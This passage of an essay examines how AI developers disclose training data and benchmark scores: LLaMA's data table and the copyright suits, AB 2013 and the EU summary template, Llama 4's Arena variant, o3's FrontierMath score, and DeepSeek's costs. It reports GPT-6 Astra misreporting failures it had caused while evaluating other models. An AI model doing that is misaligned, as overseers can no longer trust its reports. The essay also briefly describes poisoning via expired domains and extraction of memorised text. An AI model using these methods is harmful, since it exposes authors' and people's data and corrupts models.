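| C4 (a filtered version of CommonCrawl) | 783 GB | 1.06 | 15.0% |
| GitHub (computer code) | 328 GB | 0.64 | 4.5% |
| Books | 85 GB | 2.23 | 4.5% |
| Wikipedia | 83 GB | 2.45 | 4.5% |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 92 GB | 1.06 | 2.5% |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 78 GB | 1.03 | 2.0% |

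Meta drew the books from two collections, Project Gutenberg and Books3. Project Gutenberg holds books whose copyright has expired. Books3 was a section of The Pile, a free dataset for training language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Books3 as a collection of torrented books, some still in copyright.

Meta presented its list of training data as an advantage over competitors. The paper said that most existing models relied on private or undocumented data, and gave "Books – 2TB" as an example of a vague entry. LLaMA used only "publicly available" data, which meant data that anyone could download, whether or not its writers had agreed to its use.

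Books were a small part of the training data, but the paper shows why a developer would want them. LLaMA was trained on its books more than twice on average and on most web pages about once. It scored a few points below two rival models, Chinchilla and PaLM, on the MMLU benchmark. Touvron and colleagues suggested that this might be because LLaMA's training data had only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the rivals' had up to 2 terabytes of books.

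### How authors used the table

In July 2023 the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta in a federal court in California. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, they used Meta's table as the factual basis they needed to allege that Meta had copied their books. They traced the table's entry for books to Books3, then used the published description of The Pile to trace Books3 to Bibliotik, a file-sharing site for pirated books.

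The same three writers sued OpenAI on the same day. OpenAI had disclosed only that GPT-3 was trained partly on two sets of books, Books1 and Books2, so the writers estimated how many titles Books2 held and argued that only pirate libraries offered that many. OpenAI's vagueness left them with weaker initial evidence but did not prevent the lawsuit.

Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed most of the claims against Meta in November 2023, but the main one, that Meta infringed copyright by copying books for training, continued. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the writers learned that Meta had also downloaded books from Library Genesis and other pirate libraries. Meta's silence about those sources had protected it only until someone had enough evidence to sue.

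In June 2025 Chhabria ruled for Meta on that main claim. He found the writers had not shown that the copying harmed the market for their books, an important question in the American defence of fair use. Meta's models could not reproduce more than about 50 words of any of these books, and Chhabria did not accept lost licensing fees as the relevant harm. He thought writers might often win by arguing that AI could flood the market with competing books, but these writers had barely made that argument. The ruling covered only the 13 authors then in the case, and it left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other users while downloading them.

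Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup had ruled in a similar case against Anthropic that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* says there would have been no issue if Anthropic had bought the books. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The legal risk of using a book can therefore depend on where the company got it, which a list of sources reveals.

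### What Meta disclosed about Llama 2

Meta released its next models eleven days after the writers sued. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". It said that the data came to 2 trillion tokens and included none from Meta's own products. It also said that Meta had tried to remove sites with a lot of personal information and had given extra weight to the most factual sources. But it didn't name any of the sources or give their proportions. The phrase "publicly available sources" would have covered Books3, which Meta had called publicly available in the earlier paper.

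The lawsuit may have led Meta to omit the table, but this is an inference. The Llama 2 paper gives no reason for the omission, and Meta had presumably written most of the paper before the writers sued. Meta could still have foreseen the risk, because other plaintiffs had already sued OpenAI and the makers of image generators over training data. A commercial motive is also plausible, since Meta had released LLaMA only to researchers but allowed businesses to use Llama 2.

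Elsewhere in the paper, Meta still disclosed its hardware, its 3.3 million hours of processor time, its estimated carbon emissions and much about how it fine-tuned the models. It had become more secretive about data in particular, so the most likely explanations are the data's legal status and its value to rivals. By contrast, a team at Microsoft still listed Books3 among its training data in *FP8-LM* (2023), three months after the lawsuit, but that team was publishing research on a training technique and had no new chatbot to sell.

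Meta let people download Llama 2's weights, the numbers the model had learned in training, which made it unusually open. But as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) warns, "open weights does not mean open data". Anyone could run Llama 2 without knowing what data it had been trained on.

### Copying, poisoning and extraction

Rivals can copy a good mix of data, as they did with LLaMA's. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an effort to rebuild the dataset, source by source, from Meta's description. For the web pages, the RedPajama team chose a quality cut-off that left about as much text as LLaMA had used. The Microsoft team then used RedPajama's method to select pages resembling Wikipedia, and made Wikipedia and books 4.5% each of its mix, as in LLaMA.

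These readers learned the results of Meta's experiments without having to run them. For example, Meta had found that adding C4 improved performance, even though C4 and the rest of the web text both came from CommonCrawl. Meta hoped that other people would build on LLaMA, so it may not have minded sharing these results. A company that sells access to its models would have more to lose by doing so.

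A list of sources could also help someone poison a model by planting text in its training data to make it misbehave. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could buy expired web addresses listed in popular datasets and put new content there. They calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of some large image datasets for $60. LLaMA's table could help such an attacker choose a target, since it shows that Meta trained the model on Wikipedia pages more than twice as often as on ordinary web pages. But Meta published the table after training had finished, so it was useful only to an attacker who expected Meta to use the same sources again.

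Extraction is a different attack, in which someone gets a model to repeat text it has memorised. It is easier if the attacker knows which text to try. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) tested models on books from Books3. It found that Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model, had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, although models had not memorised most of the books tested. The same method could expose personal information if the training data contains private messages or medical records.

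*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) shows how outsiders can learn about an undisclosed dataset from the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A common type of tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of symbols in a sample of text, and developers often publish the order of these joins. Each join rules out any mixture of languages and sources in which some other pair would have been more common, and thousands of joins leave only a narrow range of possible mixtures.

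The method worked well for LLaMA's languages, but its estimates for the sources were far from Meta's figures. It estimated that 23.1% of the text was books and 11.3% was from the web, whereas Meta had reported 4.5% and 82%. The researchers suspected that Meta had built the tokenizer from a different sample, with more books in it. Llama 2 used the same tokenizer, so the method could not reveal anything about its new data mix, which Meta had declined to describe.

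### What outsiders could check

Outsiders want access to training data partly to check benchmark scores. If the test questions were in the training data, a model can do well by remembering the answers. Meta looked for this contamination in Llama 2 and published its analysis, but nobody else could repeat the search without the data. The same was true of OpenAI's check of GPT-4's exam results.

Researchers can also use the data to explain a model's behaviour. If a model repeats a false claim, they can search the training text to see whether the claim was common or came from a few copied pages. This can show whether the developer should filter its data differently or look for the fault in a later stage of training.

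Access to training data would also help outsiders judge some safety claims. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons before training a model. The resulting model knew much less about the subject and was hard to retrain on it. If a developer claims to have filtered its data this way, a user who sees the model refuse a dangerous question can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse. Someone with the data could search it for the material the developer claims to have removed.

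These checks require the text itself, so a list of names and percentages would not be enough. LLaMA's list was unusually useful because researchers could download the sources it named. If a company names a private archive, outsiders learn that it exists but cannot search it.

A company could instead show the data to a few evaluators in confidence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that information about training data and safeguards helps evaluators find blind spots and verify a company's claims. They also warn that competitors could steal this information and attackers could exploit it, so they recommend precautions that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. Some risk would remain, because an evaluator who works for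 several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

### Why silence about data is hard to interpret

Copyright liability looks like the kind of cost that Spence's theory requires, because a company that used pirated books risks much more by naming its sources than one that bought or licensed them. If nothing else mattered, companies with lawful data would publish their sources, and silence would be strong evidence of infringement.

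But some companies with lawful data have a valuable mix that they want to keep from rivals. Suppose that each of ten companies would earn trust worth 5 units by naming and describing its sources. Three have infringing data and would lose 7 units in lawsuits if they disclosed. Four have ordinary lawful data and would lose 1 unit. The other three have lawful data that rivals want to copy, and would lose 1 unit in legal costs and 6 in lost advantage. Only the four with ordinary lawful data would gain more than they lost, so only they disclose. Half of the six silent companies have infringing data, compared with 30% of all ten. An outsider should therefore be more suspicious of a silent company, but would be wrong half the time to conclude that its data is infringing.

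The outcome would improve if companies could reveal information relevant to copyright without helping rivals. Suppose a company publishes only the names of its sources and leaves out the proportions and filtering methods. If this reduces the commercial loss from 6 to 2, the three companies with valuable data lose 3 in total and now disclose. The infringing companies still lose 7, because the names give the authors' lawyers what they need, so only the infringing companies stay silent. This depends on most of a dataset's value being in the proportions and filtering methods. If the value is in knowing about a source that nobody else has thought of, revealing even the names would cause a large commercial loss.

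In practice, a company that avoided pirated books may still fear a lawsuit, because most web pages are under copyright and courts have not settled when training on them is lawful. The trust may also be worth much less than 5, since few customers choose a chatbot for its list of sources.

Meta's table is also weak evidence of its motives because Meta, like Anthropic when it delayed Claude, may not have expected to lose much by its decision. A company that published a similar table in 2024 would have sent a stronger signal, because it could have seen that Meta was sued.

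### Developers that publish everything

A few developers release the training data itself. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, trained early versions of its OLMo models on *Dolma* (2024), an open collection of three trillion tokens. It released a larger collection with OLMo 3 in November 2025. Ai2 also publishes its training code and intermediate versions of its models, and in 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that matches passages in a model's answers with identical text in the training data.

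Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They trained it on up to 15 trillion tokens from more than a thousand languages and published the data and how they prepared it. They left out text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, even when the text came from archives made before the request.

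These developers let outsiders check the training data directly, which is better than a costly signal. A researcher who wants to know whether a benchmark question is in Dolma can search for it without having to decide whether to trust Ai2. It is harder to check that a developer really used the data it published, but the code and intermediate models help.

Ai2 and the Swiss institutions are less useful examples for understanding commercial companies that keep their data secret. Both do research for the public and want other people to copy their work, so the proprietary cost that might deter OpenAI is close to zero for them, and disclosure may even benefit them. They do face legal risk, because public web text includes copyrighted pages, but they would gain little by hiding their data. IBM is a more useful comparison because it sells its models to businesses and still scores well on data transparency.

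Openly licensed data would reduce the legal risk for everyone. The Pile's hosts took the dataset offline after complaints about Books3. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* reports that a newer dataset, the Common Pile, replaced it with 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its creators used it to train the Comma models, which performed about as well as the smallest LLaMA and Llama 2 models. This was a respectable result for lawful data, but the leading commercial models were well ahead by 2025.

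### California's law and xAI's challenge

AB 2013, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, makes some disclosure mandatory. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train any generative AI system they have released to Californians since the start of 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the 12 topics that a summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contains copyrighted material, whether the company bought or licensed it, and how the company cleaned it. The law does not specify how much detail a summary needs. It also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

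Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the law took effect and posted a limited summary the next day. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of xAI's datasets are trade secrets, and that California would be taking the company's property without compensation. As an example, xAI says many developers would think of getting legal data from courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia, might have an advantage until its rivals found out. xAI adds that consumers care how well a model performs, so only competitors would benefit from the details.

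This is the proprietary cost in Verrecchia's model, presented as a constitutional claim. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI objects in its complaint to naming any source "beyond the Internet writ large". The argument could be sincere, but a company that had used pirated books would also have reason to make it, so the lawsuit is weak evidence of what is in xAI's data.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. PPC Land (2026) reports that Bernal found xAI's claims about trade secrets too abstract. xAI had explained how a dataset could be valuable, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. Bernal also wrote, in a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could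 learn anything useful from the summaries.

xAI did better with its argument that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, though not the likelihood it needed for an injunction. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and companies must still publish their summaries in the meantime. Its decision will concern only a temporary suspension of the law, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that a broad ruling on speech could undo similar laws elsewhere.

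AI researchers and civil-society groups have filed a brief asking the court to uphold the law, arguing that personal information, benchmark contamination and illegal material can go undetected in undisclosed data (described in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026). This is a good argument for disclosure, but the summaries companies have published so far would reveal few of these problems.

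OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes both summaries as general, especially OpenAI's. If California accepts them, he argues, xAI will find it harder to show that complying with the law necessarily means giving up a company's secrets. OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together and divides their data into broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also states that it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's summary uses similarly broad groups.

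A developer that licensed every book and one that downloaded Books3 could both publish such a summary. The question about copyrighted material does not separate them either, because any company that trains on ordinary web pages has to answer yes. Under AB 2013, companies have pooled at a low level of detail, and a careful company that wants to stand out still has to disclose more than the law appears to require.

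### The European Union's template

The European Union tells companies more precisely what to publish. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and in July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for these summaries. A company must give the approximate size of its data, name the large public datasets it used, and say whether it used licensed, user or synthetic data. It must also list the top 10% of web domains by amount of text collected, though small companies can list fewer. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply.

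The list of domains covers the kind of information that xAI calls a trade secret in California. The template protects other information by allowing broad answers. For example, a company can report the size of a text dataset as one of three bands, and the middle band, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, would include both LLaMA and Llama 2. The template therefore resembles the names-only disclosure in the example above. It harms a company with a valuable recipe less than full publication would, but it can still expose a company with infringing sources.

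Early summaries came from developers that had already published most of the information. In 2025, Apertus came with one, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, released one for its small model SmolLM3. Filling in the template took these developers little more than staff time, so their summaries are poor evidence of how a secretive company would respond.

The template also requires a company to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. LLaMA's books took up 85 of about 4,750 gigabytes, or 1.8%. Under these rules, Meta could have covered Books3 with a general description of its smaller datasets, and the writers who sued would not have found the name.

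## Performance: the benchmark scores of Llama 4 and o3

Developers that keep their training data secret usually still publish benchmark scores, because a good score helps sell the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Rivals can learn from such figures what to aim for but not how to achieve it, and nobody can sue over them as authors sued over Meta's list of books. The figures are also more meaningful to customers than pretraining loss, another performance measure, which OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026.

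Since disclosure is so easy, the unravelling argument implies that nearly every developer will publish its scores, and nearly all do. But the argument also assumes that companies cannot fake the information. A company that tests its own model chooses the version, the settings and the benchmark. If nobody else can repeat the test, the score is little better than cheap talk.

Suppose an exaggerated score brings a company *g* in sales and publicity, outsiders expose it with probability *q*, and exposure costs the company *p*. Exaggeration pays if

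g > qp.

If *g* is 3 and *p* is 10, a chance of exposure above 30% is enough to deter the company. If *p* is only 2, the company will exaggerate even when it is certain to be caught. Repeating the test therefore deters exaggeration only if customers or the press punish it enough. Even without punishment, repeating the test helps customers who see the second result before they buy.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

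Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised the rating of one of them, Maverick, on Chatbot Arena. This is a public leaderboard, run by LMArena, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. LMArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that allows for the strength of each opponent. A model rated *d* points above another should win a share of their contests equal to

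1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

Meta's announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted, gave a second-place rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. The Maverick that people could download was a different version, so Meta had attached another version's score to its product. The announcement contained no false statement, and a careful reader could have noticed the word "experimental".

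Because Meta had published Maverick's weights, people could run the model themselves, and they soon noticed that it behaved differently from the one on the leaderboard. Within days LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the leaderboard version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena promised to change its rules and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025) reported that this version came 32nd, below models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that had mostly been on sale for some time.

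AINews quoted a Meta spokesperson calling the leaderboard version "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". Meta had a partial defence. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard had not specifically forbidden customised versions, and that Meta had entered this one under a name ending in "Experimental". But Meta had not explained that the result did not apply to the model it was giving away.

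Meta got bad publicity for this. Because the weights were public, people were almost certain to find out, so Meta must have expected little damage or thought its wording was disclosure enough. Any developer able to tune a model for chat could have done the same, even if its released model was poor, so the advertised rating did little to distinguish good models from bad ones.

### Picking the best of many variants

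Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, described a less visible way to get a high rating. They collected records of 2 million Chatbot Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing secretly, they also gathered a sample of contests from early 2025, along with the unnamed models' answers about their identity.

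"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta had 27 private variants on LMArena's main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on its separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, the start-up Reka had one, and no academic laboratory had any. A company could see how each variant did, release the best one and leave the other results unpublished.

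This raises the published rating even if none of the variants is better than the others. Each rating contains some random error because it is based on a limited number of votes. Suppose Meta's 27 variants were equally good and the errors followed a normal distribution. A single rating would then have only a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 would be is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings would be 2.0 standard deviations above the variants' true level.

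Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model made by their employer, Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 10.7 points, and a company that publishes only its best result would then gain the following amounts from luck alone.

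| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard deviations | In rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 21 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24 |

Most of the gain from testing multiple variants comes from the first ten. A reader who knew how many variants a company had tried could subtract the gain expected from luck, but a company that publishes only its best score also hides how many it tried.

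LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from the noise. LMArena's better objection was to the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated picking the best of several variants. They reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, but about 50 from 20 variants in another. These figures are inconsistent, and LMArena noted that both depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had assumed.

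LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Since the best of 50 scores is 2.25 standard deviations too high, this implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, half the figure used in the table. The two estimates are compatible if LMArena's ratings are based on four times as many votes, which would halve the random error. The gain also shrinks after release. If a model's rating is 11 points too high by chance after 3,000 votes, and 3,000 new votes have no such error, the combined rating is only 5 or 6 points too high.

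In practice, a company's variants are rarely identical. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered as final candidates. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. LMArena argues that this kind of private testing benefits everyone by helping companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the company releases the version it picked and customers want what the voters liked. Meta released a different version, and a business that needs accurate summaries may not want long answers with emoticons. Maverick's fall of 30 places was probably too large to be explained by luck alone, given the effect of luck shown in the table, so most of it must have come from the tuning.

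Private variants also collect data. Cohere received 5.9% of visitors' prompts with one variant in the Arena and 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixes of data to test how much such prompts help. When Arena data rose from none to 70% of the mix, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits for other tasks were limited. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

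Both sides had a stake in this argument. Cohere enters its own models on the leaderboard, and its researchers began the study because they thought the Arena was showing one of them to visitors too rarely. LMArena needs the cooperation of the companies it ranks. It denied favouring the largest companies and said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

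Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every private result permanently and to limit how many variants a company could test, perhaps to three at a time. The policy LMArena (2025) adopted in May did neither. It lets every company test multiple variants as far as capacity allows. If a company tests more than 10 in parallel, LMArena marks the released model's rating "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. A company that tests exactly 10 avoids the mark but can still expect about three-quarters of the gain from luck that testing 27 would bring. LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, which lets others recompute the ratings but not see which companies' variants were rejected. Willison thought the unpublished scores would have been informative in themselves, because they would show how good a vendor is at building useful models.

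### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

Unlike Chatbot Arena, which measures what visitors like, FrontierMath tests whether a model's answers are correct. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, introduced it in November 2024 as a set of difficult problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems are secret so that developers cannot train models on them.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said in a livestream that every available model scored below 2% on FrontierMath. He said OpenAI was getting over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", BusinessGhana reports. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses to answer a question.

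The public learned on the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and Epoch admitted that it should have communicated more openly.

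Despite that secrecy, OpenAI had most of the questions and answers, and readers did not know this for the first weeks. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on them. The 50 solutions withheld from OpenAI offer a partial check, because a much higher score on the other 250 problems would be suspicious.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch published its own test of the model on FrontierMath on 18 April. Gülen (2025) reports that o3 scored around 10%, less than half of what OpenAI had announced. The benchmark has enough problems that chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes several other explanations from Epoch. OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and make repeated attempts. It might also have used a different set of problems, because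 an early version of FrontierMath had 180 and the version Epoch used had 290.

The change of problems cannot account for the whole gap. The Decoder gives o3's exact December score as 25.2%, or about 45 correct answers out of 180. If the larger set included those 180 problems and o3 had failed all 110 of the others, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. Some of the difference must have come from the computing power, the scaffold or the model itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on a different benchmark before its release, said that the public o3 was "a different model tuned for chat/product use" and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested.

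Epoch noted that the results OpenAI published in December included a lower figure that matched Epoch's own 10%, and Chen had mentioned the aggressive settings, so OpenAI had not lied about the score. But the higher figure got the attention, and customers who bought access to o3 in April had no evident way to get that performance. As in the Maverick case, the company advertised a product with the score of something it did not sell.

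The two cases differ in how long the claim went unchecked. Anyone could download Maverick on the day Meta announced its rating, but OpenAI announced o3's score about four months before it began selling the model. During that time rivals, investors and customers had to rely on the company's figure. The eventual correction did OpenAI little harm because people were by then paying less attention to o3. Crouse (2025) noted in *OpenAI's o3* that newer OpenAI models already outperformed o3 when the discrepancy became news.

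The disputed score no longer shows what AI can do in mathematics. Latent Space reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and Epoch declared that tier saturated, meaning that its problems were too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

Keeping the problems secret also makes scores harder to interpret, even when nobody disputes them. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post written when o3 was new, argued that some of the problems were unexpectedly easy for AI. If the next model rose from 30% to 60%, an outsider could not tell whether it had become much better at mathematics or had only solved more of the easy problems. Publishing the problems would let outsiders check, but it would also let developers train on them.

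### Who checks scores now

Several organisations now test models after release. Epoch AI runs benchmarks and combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company Artificial Analysis publishes a similar index, along with prices and speeds. METR, a nonprofit, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a skilled person would need. These testers run the version customers can buy and use the same procedure for every developer, so a company gains little by reporting scores from a flattering variant. Many testers still depend on the developers for early access or money, as Epoch did for FrontierMath.

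Developers still publish comparisons that are hard to interpret. According to MindStudio, a vendor of AI tools, OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra showed a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. OpenAI ran Astra with software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, but compared its score with those that older models got under less favourable conditions. Astra may well be much better, but the chart cannot show how much of the improvement came from the software.

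Some benchmarks are flawed. Epoch has begun to review benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the results for eight in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

A single overall score can also mislead a buyer who needs a model for one kind of work. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra's lead came from mathematics. Fable was ahead on software engineering, 167 to 164, so a software company that chose by the overall index would have picked the weaker model for its purpose. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on a separate set of 206 professional tasks but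 did badly at software engineering.

Epoch tried to get closer to real jobs by testing models on its own work. In the first round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the same work from an employee. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

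The researchers gave three reasons why benchmarks overstate how well models do at work. Benchmark designers often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to score well on benchmarks.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November 2026. All six, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of the employee standard, and so did the two that top Epoch's index. So a model can lead the index and still not do the work as well as an employer expects, although these tasks came from a single research institute and other employers may expect less.

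Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work.

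## Open weights: DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

Open weights made it easy to catch Meta's misleading claim about Maverick. When a developer releases weights, outsiders can test the model however they like, study its internal workings and retrain it, none of which they can do with only a system card. The developer also can't take back weights that others have downloaded, whereas it can later correct a chart or rewrite a safety framework.

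This matters most when the developer has missed a danger. Suppose criminals find a way to use a model that causes 1 unit of harm a month, and the developer notices after three months. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can block that use and the harm stops at 3 units. If the criminals have the weights and use them for three years, the harm reaches 36 units. The developer can publish a safer version, but the criminals have no reason to switch to it. Safety training won't stop them for long either, because a skilled person with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

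Releasing a model's weights has an advantage as a signal because the developer can't take them back. A business that rents a model depends on the developer's future prices and policies, while one that has downloaded the weights can keep using them even if new managers change the developer's aims and keep later models closed.

### What DeepSeek revealed

DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) disclosed much of what OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4, including the model's size, hardware and training method. V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into small networks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. In most layers, V3 routes each token to 8 of 256 experts, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, which saves a great deal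 of computing.

In January 2025 the company released R1, which it made by training V3 to reason at length. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explained the method. They gave the model problems with known answers, had it write 16 solutions to each, and scored every solution with a program. Training then made a solution more likely if it scored above its group's average and less likely if it scored below. The strength of the adjustment for solution *i*, with score *r*ᵢ, depends on

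Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If right answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The rarer a right answer is, the more strongly training reinforces it. This stage needs no human-written examples of reasoning. A preliminary model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

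DeepSeek revealed much less about its data. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with a larger share of mathematics and code than it used for V3's predecessor. A later revision of the R1 paper adds that this text came from web pages and e-books, but doesn't list them. DeepSeek had already published its training method, so competition alone doesn't explain very well why it withheld these details. Concern about copyright may be a better explanation, as it may be for Llama 2, but competition could still matter because a good dataset can be harder to rebuild than a published algorithm.

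### What the cost figure left out

DeepSeek calculated its training costs by counting the hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran and assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. It published V3's costs in December 2024 and R1's in September 2025.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
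| V3: later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Creating data for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

The V3 report states plainly that its total of $5.576 million leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Because DeepSeek counted only rent for computing, the figure also omits salaries and the price of buying 2,048 chips. V3's later training used reasoning examples from an early R1 model, and the 5,000 hours listed for that stage can hardly include making that model. So $5.6 million is roughly what someone who already knew exactly how to train V3 would spend to train it once.

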